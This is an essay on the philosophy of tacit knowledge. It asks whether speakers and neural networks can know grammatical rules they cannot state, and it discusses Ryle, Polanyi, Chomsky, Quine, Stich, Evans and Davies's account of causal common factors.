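# Unconscious knowledge in people and machine learners: whether a system can know rules it cannot state

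## What does it mean to know something unconsciously?

Unconscious knowledge, which philosophers more often call tacit knowledge, is knowledge that guides what people do although they cannot put it into words. Grammar is the standard example. An English speaker who hears the sentence "What did Anna meet the man who wrote?" will reject it at once, even though she can work out that Anna met a man who wrote something and the speaker wants to know what he wrote. Unless she has studied linguistics, she cannot say which rule the sentence breaks, only that it sounds wrong. Linguists have a rule for such cases, roughly that a question word at the front of an English sentence cannot fill a gap inside a relative clause like "who wrote". In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky held that ordinary speakers know rules of this kind, and philosophers have argued about that claim ever since.

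The same puzzle arises for machines. Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to sort English sentences into good and bad. It sorts new sentences correctly, including the one about Anna, but it cannot state the rule because its only output is a single number, high for good sentences and low for bad ones.

Knowledge is explicit if its owner can put it into words when suitably asked. Tacit knowledge is an internal state that carries the content of a rule and causes behaviour, though its owner cannot state the rule. Conforming to a rule requires much less. Behaviour conforms if it fits the rule, whatever produces it, so a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity.

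### Knowing how and knowing that

The quickest answer to the puzzle is that the speaker doesn't know any rule, only how to speak English. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the modern distinction between knowing how and knowing that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces the long debate over it. Knowing that Turin is in Italy is knowing a fact, while knowing how to swim is being able to do something. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, a swimmer may kick 75 times a minute, but she doesn't need any opinion about her kick rate in order to swim. If speaking is like swimming, the grammarian's rules describe what speakers do, and we don't need to ask whether speakers know them.

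Ryle thought that knowing how could not be a kind of knowing that, because this would lead to a regress. If every intelligent act required first considering the right proposition, then considering that proposition, which people can also do well or badly, would require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end. Carl Ginet replied that people can act on facts without first contemplating them. A person leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without rehearsing that fact to herself. If people can use knowledge this way, the regress does not begin. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that all knowing how is knowing that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. Critics object that a beginner can watch a swimmer, be told that he could swim that way too, and truly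 believe it, yet still be unable to swim. Defenders reply that he knows the fact only by looking and does not know it "practically". Critics find that word obscure, or suspect that it already assumes the idea of knowing how.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, Ginet's door example shows that knowledge of a fact can guide an action without the person thinking of that fact at the time. It is not a case of tacit knowledge, though, because the person at the door could tell you about the knob if you asked.

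Anthony Kenny and Michael Devitt have both held that command of a language is just an ability. Michael Dummett, in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, thought this description inept, and he illustrated why with a P. G. Wodehouse joke in which a character, asked whether she can speak Spanish, replies that she doesn't know because she has never tried. The same reply about swimming could make sense, because a person who has never swum knows what swimming is and can try it. A person with no Spanish cannot even try to speak it, because she doesn't know what to do. She could not tell a real Spanish conversation from two pranksters trading Spanish-sounding nonsense. Most of learning a language is therefore learning what to do, and Dummett counts this as knowledge as substantial as theory. Yet for a mother tongue it cannot be explicit theory, since the learner would already need a language in which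 to state it.

This seems right in that the Spanish speaker has some knowledge the other person lacks. But nothing in the joke shows that this knowledge is the linguist's rule.

If she does know that the rule holds, her state should meet the conditions that philosophers place on knowing any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the traditional three: the thing must be true, the person must believe it, and the belief must be justified. The last condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, such as a confident but groundless belief that a coin will land tails. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have agreed that these conditions are not enough, because a justified belief can also be true by luck. For example, a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water does not know that there is water there, even if there happens to be some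 under a rock.

A rule of grammar easily counts as true, provided the linguist has described English correctly. It is harder to say that the speaker believes the rule, because she has never considered it and might not understand it if she heard it. She also seems to lack justification, since she has no reasons to give. But on one family of theories she doesn't need reasons, because a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

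Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a person can know something without believing it. He described an examinee, called Albert in the encyclopedia's version, who is sure that he knows no English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, Albert offers 1603 as a guess. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned the dates once and retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but does not believe it, and many ordinary people seem to agree. Others reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly. Either way, the case is quite different from knowledge of grammar, because Albert can state the date and lacks only confidence in it, whereas a speaker who is confident about a sentence may be unable to state the rule behind it.

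### How much prompting is allowed?

According to Dummett, someone knows something explicitly if suitable enquiry or prompting can elicit a statement of it from him. He leaves vague how much prompting is allowed. A man who cannot answer when you wake him in the middle of the night may still know the answer. But Dummett thinks the prompting goes beyond all reasonable bounds in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates leads an untaught slave boy to a truth of geometry by asking him questions.

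Below explicit knowledge he places implicit knowledge, in a strict sense: a person cannot state what they know unaided but recognises a statement of it when they meet one. For example, a good speller may write "fitting" but "crediting", and "referring" but "proffering", without being able to say why. If he is told that English doubles the final consonant only when the last syllable is stressed and has a short vowel, he will probably agree, after a little thought, that this is the rule he follows. He has to recognise both that the rule is correct and that it had been guiding him. He need not have known the technical vocabulary beforehand. Someone who always gets "who" and "whom" right but has never heard the word "accusative" can also have implicit knowledge of the rule, if she recognises it once she understands the explanation.

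Dummett does not think this applies to a whole language. A full statement of the principles behind English would be a large theory that most speakers would not understand, and those who did would disagree about whether it was correct. The knowledge of Chomsky's speaker is therefore harder to bring to consciousness than the speller's, since even a clear statement of the rule may not be enough. Tacit knowledge, as defined above, covers both cases.

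The test was designed for subjects that can talk. A dog fails it because it can't speak, and the network fails it because it outputs only a single number, so we can't infer anything from either failure about what is going on inside.

### Three things "inaccessible" can mean

Writers on tacit knowledge often call it inaccessible. They may mean that the person who has it cannot report it, is not conscious of it, or cannot use it when reasoning about other things. Often all three are true, but some can be true without the others.

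Faces show that a person can be conscious of something and unable to report it. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that almost any description of a person fits millions of others, though we could tell him from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness by picking eyes, lips and chins from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture served only as one clue among others. The witness had seen the face in full view but lacked the words to describe it. For this reason, Polanyi insisted that what we cannot tell is not the same as what is unconscious. His example is a skier racing down a slope, who is intensely aware of his body but cannot tell by what principles he keeps his balance. Polanyi compares the skier with people in an experiment who learned to switch off an unpleasant noise with a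 muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

Blindsight is the best-known candidate for the opposite case, in which correct answers come without consciousness. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report that they are blind in part of their visual field. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz describes how some of them, when made to choose between alternatives, choose correctly at a high rate but insist that they are "just guessing". The usual reading is that they see without awareness, so their answers use information that never becomes conscious. Ian Phillips (2021) argues instead that the patients have poor but conscious vision and are too cautious to call it seeing, so they are conscious of more than they report.

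Ryle took an example of failed reasoning from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him a further proposition, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this, can repeat it and has it consciously in mind, but he still cannot draw the conclusion. Stanley replies that such a pupil has not really understood the word "if". He may be right, but in that case being able to state a rule is poor evidence of having grasped it.

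It is easy to imagine someone who has a belief but cannot state it. Gareth Evans thought a belief must be able to serve many different projects. A woman who believes that the soup contains cyanide will refuse it herself and keep it away from her friends, and she would still do both if she lost the power of speech.

### The cyclist and his equation

The most troublesome example in this literature is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the formula for staying upright. A cyclist tipping over by an angle α must steer toward that side, into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is his speed.

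A rider going round a curve of radius r at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/r. At a small lean of α radians, the rider stops tipping further when this acceleration is about gα, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so r ≈ v²/(gα). At 5 metres a second and a lean of about six degrees, the radius is roughly 25 metres. At twice the speed and the same lean, it is about 100 metres.

Few cyclists could state this, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner from falling. Polanyi writes that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly", which suggests that the successful rider does know it in some fashion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a cyclist to make the opposite point, that equations can describe her motion correctly without her knowing them. By the same reasoning, the rules of grammar might describe a person's speech without that person knowing them.

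The facts about cycling favour the sceptic. A rider might simply turn the handlebars towards the side on which he is falling, and keep turning until the fall stops. He would follow something close to the right curve at every speed, although nothing in him squares a number. The formula would still describe his path. So a rule can describe a system that does not know the rule, and we need evidence about what goes on inside the system to tell whether it does. This does not prove that speakers are like the cyclist, but anyone who credits them with knowledge of grammar needs to argue for it.

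Polanyi had less at stake here than Chomsky. His slogan, that we can know more than we can tell, is mainly about skill and recognition. He thought that when we recognise a face or a disease, we rely on the details but attend to the whole, and that we lose the whole if we attend to the details instead. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. Lists of symptoms are no use to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. Teachers do pass such skills on, but this doesn't refute Polanyi, because the pupil always has to discover by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him.

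Polanyi's claim doesn't require rules. It could be true even if no formula exists for what an experienced doctor sees in a patient. Chomsky makes the narrower claim that a speaker's mind already contains definite rules, which a linguist could write down. If her mind contains no such rules, the claim is false, however well she talks. The ability to recognize faces or diagnose patients is therefore good evidence for Polanyi's claim but very weak evidence for Chomsky's.

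### Rules that nobody wrote

Neural networks revive the narrower claim, because the people who build them do not write in the rules. A network takes its input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training compares each output with the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After enough repetitions, the outputs are mostly right.

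A language model is a large network of this sort. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody programs a rule about relative clauses into it at either stage. Whatever English grammar the model has learned is stored in billions of weights, which an engineer can print out but can't interpret just by reading them.

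Unlike the network with one number, a language model can talk, so we can give it Dummett's test, and it may well pass. But its training text includes grammar books. When it correctly states the rule about Anna's sentence, the statement may come from those books and have no connection to whatever makes the model write good English. The same doubt applies to a linguistics student who has memorised a textbook.

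Whether a speaker or a network knows a rule it cannot state involves three questions. The first is whether a single state, in the speaker's head or the network's weights, produces the verdicts on all the sentences the rule covers, or whether a patchwork of separate habits happens to agree with the rule. Experiments can help answer this. The second is whether that state, if it exists, has content. It would have to be about question words and relative clauses, as a map is about a town, and not just trigger the right verdicts, as a tap on the knee triggers a kick. The third is whether a state with that content is knowledge. A person could accept that the speaker has such a state and still deny that it is knowledge, because she doesn't believe the rule, has no reasons for it, or wouldn't recognise it if she saw it. Dummett notes that Chomsky was prepared to replace "knowledge" with "cognition"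 if people objected. This gives up only the claim that the state is knowledge, and Chomsky still needs a state in the speaker's head that has the rule as its content.

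## Why did Chomsky say that speakers know rules they cannot state?

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky wrote that every speaker of a language has "mastered and internalized a generative grammar". Speakers need not be aware of its rules, and Chomsky thought they could not become aware of most of them. Speakers may also be wrong about their own language, so a linguist should try to describe what they know, even where it differs from what they report. Chomsky compared this with the study of vision, where people's accounts of what they see are good evidence, but the theory has to explain what they actually see.

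A generative grammar is a set of rules explicit enough that someone with no feel for the language could apply them. The rules determine which strings of words are sentences and how the words in each sentence group into phrases. They have to spell out the language's regular patterns, whereas traditional grammars list the exceptions in detail and leave the reader to pick up the regular patterns from a few examples.

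Three rules can describe a small part of English. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase. A noun phrase is "the" followed by a noun, and it can also end with "that" and a verb phrase. These rules produce "the dog chased the cat". They also produce "the dog chased the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", because a noun phrase can contain a verb phrase, which contains another noun phrase, and so on. So three rules and a short list of words can produce an unlimited number of sentences.

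### Competence and performance

Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of their language "competence", and their use of it on particular occasions "performance". Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it reflects competence only indirectly. Chomsky also gave the example of a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most people can't make sense of this at first reading, even though it only puts one good English phrase, "the boy who the students recognized", inside another, "the man who the boy pointed out". Chomsky counted the sentence as grammatical but not acceptable, and blamed the limits of memory. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may be unable to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head.

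This explanation is fair because there is separate evidence for the memory limit. Pencil and paper help people understand nested sentences, and each further layer of nesting makes a sentence harder. Without such evidence, a linguist could blame performance whenever speakers disagreed with his grammar.

Chomsky also held that a generative grammar describes the knowledge people draw on when they produce or understand sentences, not the steps they go through. This makes it hard to say what "internalized" means, since the grammar must be in the speaker's head in some form, but the speaker's mind need not apply its rules in the order the linguist does.

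### Turning a statement into a question

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a yes-no question by moving "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man happy?" Someone who had encountered only short sentences like this might conclude that the rule is "move the first 'is' to the front" or "find the subject, and move the 'is' that comes after it to the front".

The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker would say. The subject is the whole phrase "the man who is tall", as you can check by replacing it with "he". Moving the "is" that follows this phrase gives the right question, "Is the man who is tall happy?"

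Moving the last "is" would also have worked here, but it turns "The man is happy that she is here" into "Is the man is happy that she here?" Counting from the start of the sentence doesn't work either. In "The man who is tall and who is waiting outside is happy", the third "is" has to move, and a longer subject could put any number of others before it.

Linguists call a rule structure-dependent if it applies to phrases of any length and ignores the position of words in the string. Chomsky proposed that in every human language, all the rules that relate sentences to one another are structure-dependent. He predicted that no language forms questions by reversing the word order, swapping odd-numbered and even-numbered words, or putting a marker in the exact middle of the sentence. A programmer could easily implement any of these rules. People might master them too, but Chomsky expected them to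 do so the way they solve a puzzle, not the way they learn a language.

The question rule is simple enough that a speaker, like Dummett's good speller, might recognise it if it were stated. Barber (2003), in his *Introduction* to a collection on the epistemology of language, gives a harder case. "The fact that he has resigned won't change anything" is fine. "The fact that he hasn't resigned will change anything", said with ordinary stress, is not, although it too has a negative before "anything". Linguists explain this by a relation called c-command. One part of a sentence c-commands another if neither contains the other and the next larger phrase around the first also contains the second. "Anything" needs a negative, or a word of similar effect, that c-commands it. "Won't" does this in the first sentence, but "hasn't" does not in the second, because it is inside the subject. Speakers reject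 the bad sentence at once, but hardly any of them could say why or would recognise the explanation.

### "I had a book stolen"

Speakers can also overlook facts about a single sentence. Chomsky observed that few people notice how many ways there are to understand "I had a book stolen". He brought out three by lengthening it, roughly like this:

- "I had a book stolen from my car last night" (someone stole it from me).
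- "I had a book stolen by a thief I was paying" (I got someone to steal it).
- "I almost had a book stolen, but a guard stopped me at the door" (I nearly managed to steal it).

Most hearers then agree that the short sentence can have all three meanings. Chomsky said that these prompts make an obscure intuition evident without teaching the hearer anything new about his language. He cited Plato's *Meno* as a precedent. Dummett thought that Socrates prompted the boy far too much in that dialogue.

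Another of Chomsky's examples is a difference that even linguists were slow to notice. "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" seem to have the same structure. But "I expected a specialist to examine John" means the same as "I expected John to be examined by a specialist", while "I persuaded a specialist to examine John" doesn't mean the same as "I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist", because the person I persuaded has changed. Chomsky admitted that his own earlier sketches of English grammar had missed this difference. If he could miss it, introspection is a poor way to find out what rules one has.

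In all these cases, the prompting elicits a judgement about particular sentences. The hearer who now sees three meanings in "I had a book stolen" still can't say which rules produce them.

### Three candidates for what the speaker knows

In *What Every Speaker Knows*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1971) distinguished three kinds of things a speaker might know. The speaker might know facts about particular sentences, for example that "I had a book stolen" is ambiguous. They might know the rules of their own language, such as the rule for English questions. Or they might know universal grammar, the principles that all human languages share, which would include structure-dependence.

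Stich found it surprisingly hard to establish what Chomsky thought speakers know. Chomsky plainly attributed tacit knowledge of the universal principles to children, but he preferred to say that speakers have "mastered", "internalized" or "internally represented" the rules of a particular language. He also wrote, however, that a generative grammar is an attempt to specify what the speaker actually knows. Since such a grammar consists largely of rules, it seems fair to read him as claiming that speakers know those rules too.

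Stich himself denied all three. He argued against knowledge of particular sentences by imagining a Bedouin who always takes the correct turn at a dry riverbed but has never heard of degrees or compass points. The man knows at most that he must turn *this* way, not that he must turn thirty degrees. Similarly, a speaker may have no concept of a grammatical sentence and know only that this string of words is like those others. Stich thought that the speaker usually learns even this on hearing the string, as people learn the taste of a drink by tasting it. On that view, a child who learns a language acquires a capacity to gain such knowledge, and the hearer of "I had a book stolen" discovers its three meanings when the linguist prompts him. Stich admitted that he was more convinced of this than his arguments justified.

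He is probably right about sentences that nobody has heard, because there are infinitely many of them and it would be strange to credit a speaker with a belief about each. But the capacity itself needs explaining, and Chomsky proposed the grammar to explain it.

Stich objected that the word "knowledge" adds nothing when applied to rules and universal principles. A theory of projectiles correctly describes the path of a stone, but nobody concludes that the stone knows the theory. Similarly, the fact that a grammar correctly describes a speaker's judgements does not show that the speaker knows the grammar. To answer this objection, Chomsky has to rely on his arguments that something like the grammar is at work inside the speaker.

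### Chomsky's arguments

Chomsky started from the fact that people produce and understand sentences unlike any they have met before. He argued that neither habit nor association could explain this, because the new sentences need not resemble the old ones in any way psychologists could describe. Since the brain is finite, it must contain a finite system that can handle an unlimited number of sentences. This is a good argument against a stored list of sentences, but it doesn't establish which system the speaker has, and W. V. Quine soon pointed out that different sets of rules can yield exactly the same sentences.

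Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, describes how linguists in the 1960s wrote separate rules for separate constructions, such as the passive. By 1981 Chomsky had replaced these with a single rule, in effect "move anything anywhere", and general conditions that block the ungrammatical results. The newer theory has no separate rule for forming questions. If it is correct, no speaker ever knew the earlier question rule, even though everyone's questions conform to it.

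Chomsky's account of learning also bears on whether the speaker's state has content. In *Aspects*, he describes a child learning a language as building a theory of it. The sentences she hears are her data, and she selects a grammar that fits them from those a human language could have. Chomsky used "grammar" for both the linguist's theory and the child's, and he acknowledged the ambiguity. He also warned that the child doesn't consciously formulate anything. If children do learn this way, what they acquire would look much more like knowledge, because it is about the language, as any theory is about its subject, and it rests on evidence.

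The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that such knowledge is like training wheels. A child might need hypotheses to learn a language and then speak without using them. A more serious worry is that we know only that children end up with the right judgements. Testing hypotheses would lead to those judgements, but so would making many small adjustments after errors, as in training a neural network, without ever framing a hypothesis.

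His best-known argument concerns how little evidence the child has. Hornstein lists four shortcomings in what the child hears. She hears a finite number of sentences, but her eventual knowledge covers an unlimited number. Much of what she hears is slurred, broken off or mispronounced. Adults don't correct her systematically, and she takes little notice when they try. She probably takes in only simple sentences, because her memory and attention span are short. Hornstein considers this last point the most important. "Is the man happy?" fits both rules for questions, so a child who took in only sentences like that would have no evidence that the correct rule depends on the subject rather than the position of the word.

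If children nevertheless avoid the rule "move the first 'is'", they may have been born inclined to look for structure. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this by having thirty children aged three to five ask yes-no questions. The children made mistakes, but after examining these in a second experiment, Crain and Nakayama concluded that the children tried only structure-dependent rules. However, a three-year-old has already heard a great deal of English, so the result is better evidence of which rules children have by that age than of where the rules came from. The argument also depends on children rarely hearing questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", or learning nothing from them when they do.

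Even if the argument succeeds and children are born favouring structure-dependent rules, it doesn't follow that they know that human languages have such rules. Stich remarked that a theory may describe exactly how a child's body is disposed to develop, though the child knows nothing of the theory. For support, Chomsky cited Leibniz, who wrote that certain principles are as necessary to thought as muscles and sinews are to walking, although we never think of them. But a person can walk without knowing anything about sinews. Hornstein himself says that Chomsky regarded learning a language as closer to growth than to learning in the usual sense. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of the child as a theorist, because the more the grammar simply grows, the less reason we have to think the child has found it out.

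### From knowledge to a state of the brain

In later work Chomsky described speakers' knowledge in terms of a language faculty, a part of the mind or brain specialised for language. On this account, the faculty begins in much the same state in everyone, and experience brings it to a mature state, the person's I-language. Chomsky contrasted this with an E-language, meaning English or Tagalog as something a community shares. As Hornstein explains the view, a speaker's knowledge of English is a particular mental or brain state, and the question of what justifies it does not arise. Chomsky also rejected the demand that speakers be able to become conscious of their grammar. If a theory perfectly described everything the language faculty does between a sound reaching the ear and the hearer understanding it, he argued, insisting that the hearer also be conscious of the process would demand of psychology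 something that nobody demands of any other science.

Smith (2008), in *What Remains of Our Knowledge of Language*, explains why it is hard to keep calling such a state knowledge. Someone who knows a fact could have been wrong about it. But on Chomsky's later view, a person's language does not exist apart from the state of her language faculty, so she has nothing to be right or wrong about. Many people in the north of England say "give it me", which sounds wrong to most Americans. If both groups were trying to know a single English language, one of them might be mistaken. If each person has only an I-language, neither group is mistaken, because their language faculties are just in slightly different states.

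Smith regards this as a real change of mind, since Chomsky once claimed that speakers have an unusual kind of knowledge and now denies that they have knowledge of anything. In between, he tried a new word, "cognize". Collins (2007), in *Linguistic competence without knowledge of language*, argues that the distinction between competence and performance only singles out one of the several systems that work together when someone speaks, and does not depend on any serious notion of knowledge. On that reading, little of importance has changed. Chomsky's wording in 1965 supports Smith, since he wrote then of what the speaker "actually knows". But Collins seems right about the linguistics, because the explanation of why people stumble over "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" works equally well if we never call the grammar knowledge. Chomsky could therefore keep his theory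 without the word, though he gave up the claim that had attracted philosophers.

Some philosophers still defend the claim that speakers know the rules of their grammar. Knowles (2000), in *Knowledge of grammar as a propositional attitude*, defends the strong view that people know grammatical principles in much the way they know ordinary facts. Robert Matthews defends a weaker view in a discussion of theories of meaning that Barber summarises. The discussion concerns Harvey, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. A mechanism in Harvey's head turns each sentence he hears into a thought with the right meaning, without consulting any theory. Schiffer concluded that Harvey understands the language but knows no theory of it. Matthews replies that Harvey does know the theory in a modest sense, because it specifies what his mechanism computes. Whether he knows its basic principles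 in any stronger sense is a matter for experiment. By the modest standard a pocket calculator knows arithmetic, and Chomsky was claiming far more than that in 1965. In *Knowledge of Language Redux*, Collins (2008) observes that Matthews, Smith and Georges Rey are all willing to keep the phrase "knowledge of language", though none of them gives a theory of knowledge any real part in explaining language.

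Smith thinks a speaker's judgements about particular sentences still count as knowledge when they are correct because of the underlying grammar, even though the speaker can give no reasons for them. These judgements can be wrong. A reader who rejects the sentence about the boy and the students is mistaken about his own language, because his grammar permits the sentence and his memory failed. Smith compares such judgements to a person's knowledge of what she is thinking, which also needs no evidence and can also go wrong. On this view, the first of Stich's candidates is knowledge, but speakers can put it into words by saying that a sentence sounds wrong.

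Speakers can know the rules only if the state of their language faculty carries the rules' content, and Chomsky came to doubt this as well. Barber quotes his remark that "representation", as linguists use the word, does not mean "representation of" anything. If so, the rule belongs only to the linguist's description of the state. Smith disagrees, saying that the faculty's states have content although the faculty itself knows nothing. Rey argues, in Barber's summary, that linguists explain speech as a kind of computation, and that computation requires symbols that stand for something, so it is more charitable to Chomsky to overlook his denials. Speakers may well have tacit knowledge of grammar if Rey is right, despite what Chomsky later said about it. But if Chomsky's denials are right, a speaker has a mechanism that delivers the correct verdicts, and it is no longer obvious how she differs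 from the cyclist whose path fits an equation.

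## What separates knowing a rule from merely fitting it?

A cyclist's path fits the equation for staying upright even if the cyclist has never heard of the equation. W. V. Quine thought Chomsky had given no reason to believe that speakers relate to their grammar any differently. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammar books. One book is based heavily on Latin grammar, and the other on a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that both sets of rules allow exactly the same sentences, and that the boys from both schools sound alike by the end of the course.

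In Quine's terms, a rule fits someone's behaviour if it describes that behaviour correctly. Both books therefore fit the speech of all the boys and of native speakers. A rule guides behaviour if it helps to cause that behaviour, so each book guides only the boys who learned from it. Quine thought that no rules guide native speakers, apart from a few they remember from school.

Chomsky needs something between fitting a rule and being able to state it. On his view, a native speaker follows one set of rules rather than another that allows the same sentences, although she can state neither. Quine asked what could make this true. The speaker's judgments about sentences can't show which set she follows, because both sets predict all of those judgments.

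Quine argued that Chomsky's claim about what speakers have in mind adds something only if very different grammars of similar simplicity could allow the same sentences. He expected that they could, since in mathematics the same theorems often follow from different sets of axioms. If every rival to the simplest grammar were far more complicated, linguists could go on looking for the simplest grammar that fits, as they always had, and make no claim about speakers' minds.

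Asking the speakers doesn't help either. Suppose one grammar divides the end of "Anna ran up a bill" into "ran up" and "a bill", and another divides it into "ran" and "up a bill". A linguist could ask native speakers which parts are the real ones, but Quine objected that a linguist who needs a test to give sense to the phrase "real parts" doesn't yet understand his own question. Quine thought it more promising to see which changes to a sentence speakers accept. They accept changing "Anna ran up a hill" to "Up a hill Anna ran", but not "Anna ran up a bill" to "Up a bill Anna ran", which suggests that "up a bill" is not a unit. Linguists routinely use evidence like this. But two grammars that divide "ran up a bill" differently might both exclude "Up a bill Anna ran", so the evidence might not decide between them.

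Quine also wrote that a rule does not guide a person unless he "knows the rule and can state it". He gave little argument for this. Presumably it appealed to him because anyone can hear a schoolboy recite his rules, and he wanted talk of unconscious guidance to connect with something equally observable. He did not rule out that somebody might manage this. However, being able to state a rule and being guided by it can occur separately. A boy may still be able to recite Jespersen long after he has begun to speak English by ear, or he may forget the book but keep the habits it gave him. If guidance is a matter of cause and effect, as Quine said, we need to find out what produces the boy's speech, and his ability to recite the rules is only part of the evidence.

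Jerry Fodor had already proposed a way to infer the causes, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a robot follows a list of instructions and perfectly simulates the way Ruth ties her shoes. Fodor reasoned that like effects have like causes, so Ruth probably follows the same instructions, even if she can't say what they are. The Danish schools are a counterexample, since the boys talk alike for different reasons. Fodor could answer that a perfect simulation must match more than the finished performance. But Johnson and Lepore (2004) point out in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* that he would then have to explain what else it must match.

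### Two readers

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, using a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Its 100 sentences include "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One person might learn the meaning of each sentence separately, while another learns what the twenty words mean and how to combine them. Both would understand every sentence correctly, but Evans said that the causes of their understanding differ. In the person who has learned the words, one state helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences about John, and another helps to explain how she understands all ten about being bald.

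Martin Davies developed this account from 1987 onwards, and his example about reading aloud makes its consequences easy to calculate. Each string has one of five first consonants (say b, f, h, m or p), one of five vowels, and one of five last consonants (say d, g, k, n or t), which makes 125 possible strings. Some are words, like "bat" and "fig", and others, like "huk", are not. The spelling is regular, so 15 rules, one for each letter, fix every pronunciation. Each rule covers the 25 strings that contain its letter, and reading any one string takes three rules.

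Two people can pronounce all 125 strings correctly in different ways. The rule reader has 15 internal components, one for each letter, while the memoriser has learned the 125 pronunciations one at a time. The 15 rules fit both people's answers. But the rule reader uses the same "b" component to say "bat", "bed" and "big", whereas the memoriser uses three unrelated memories.

Davies defines tacit knowledge by this difference. A person tacitly knows a rule if a single internal component, called a causal common factor, helps to produce all the responses that fall under the rule. For a set of rules, the causes inside the person must match the steps for working out the answers from the rules. Working out "bat" takes the rules for b, a and t, so the components for those letters must combine to produce the reader's answer. The memoriser conforms to the 15 rules without tacitly knowing any of them.

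This gives Quine the observable differences he asked for, though they don't show up while both people are reading well. If each loses one component, a rule reader who loses the one for b can no longer read 25 strings, a fifth of the total, while the memoriser can no longer read one. If each loses two components, the memoriser loses two strings. The rule reader loses 50 when both components are for the same position, such as b and f, and 45 when they are for different positions, such as b and a, because five strings contain both.

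The rule reader also can't lose the ability to read "bat" and no other word. If she can still read "bet" and "fat", she has the components for b, a and t, which are all she needs to read "bat". The memoriser can easily forget "bat" and remember every other word.

The rule reader should recover all 24 other strings that begin with b, without further lessons, once a teacher reminds her how to say "bat", while the memoriser recovers only "bat". If the school decides that b will stand for the sound of v, the rule reader can change all 25 pronunciations at once, but the memoriser has to change them one by one.

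Rule-learners and memorisers differ most in how they learn. Someone who learns letter by letter could in principle master the system from five strings, such as "bad", "feg", "hik", "mon" and "put", which between them contain each of the 15 letters once. She can then read the other 120 strings without being taught them, whereas a memoriser needs a lesson for each one. If the teacher adds s as a sixth first consonant, learning one more rule lets her read 25 more strings.

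Most readers of English seem to have both rules for regular spellings and a memory for particular words. If brain damage can impair either one, that would explain why some patients can still read familiar words aloud but fail on invented ones like "slint", while others read invented words fairly well but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint".

These patterns are evidence of a common factor, but they do not constitute one. Imagine that the memoriser's brain stores his 125 memories in order of the strings' first letters, so that one small injury destroys all 25 for strings beginning with b. He then loses the same strings as a rule reader who has lost the component for b. Relearning would still tell them apart, unless the memoriser also had a mechanism that restored the other 24 memories whenever he relearned one. Even then, he would read each string from a separate memory, with no common factor.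 Johnson and Lepore mention that Davies himself devised a thought experiment in which this kind of evidence misleads.

Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would settle such cases. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, thought Evans had this backwards, because evidence about learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we accepted. Research may usually work as Wright described, but the memoriser with the restoring mechanism suggests that Evans was right in principle. If someone could change only the memoriser's memory for "bat" while he was reading, he would still read "bed" as before.

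### Stored rules and built-in rules

The component for b could take two forms. The rule reader might have something like an internal sentence, "b at the start stands for the first sound in 'bat'", which a general mechanism looks up and applies. Or she might have a small mechanism that responds to b by producing that sound, without any internal sentence. Shop tills could differ in the same way. One till might store the sales tax rate as a number in its memory, where the manager can change it. Another might have a circuit that always adds a fifth to the price, though no part of it contains a statement that the tax is 20 per cent.

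Davies's definition covers both forms, because in each of them one component is responsible for all 25 strings. Under this definition, Chomsky needs to show only that the division of work in speakers' brains matches the rules of grammar. If tacit knowledge required internal sentences, he would need to show that speakers have a set of formulas in their heads.

There is also a good argument that some rules have to be built in. A stored rule does nothing until something applies it. If a system needed a second stored rule to apply the first, it would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll's pupil, who had all the premises but never reached the conclusion, was stuck in much the same way. At some point a mechanism must act in accordance with a rule without consulting a stored one. In the rule reader, the instruction to say the three sounds from left to right could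 well be built in, even if the 15 rules for letters are stored.

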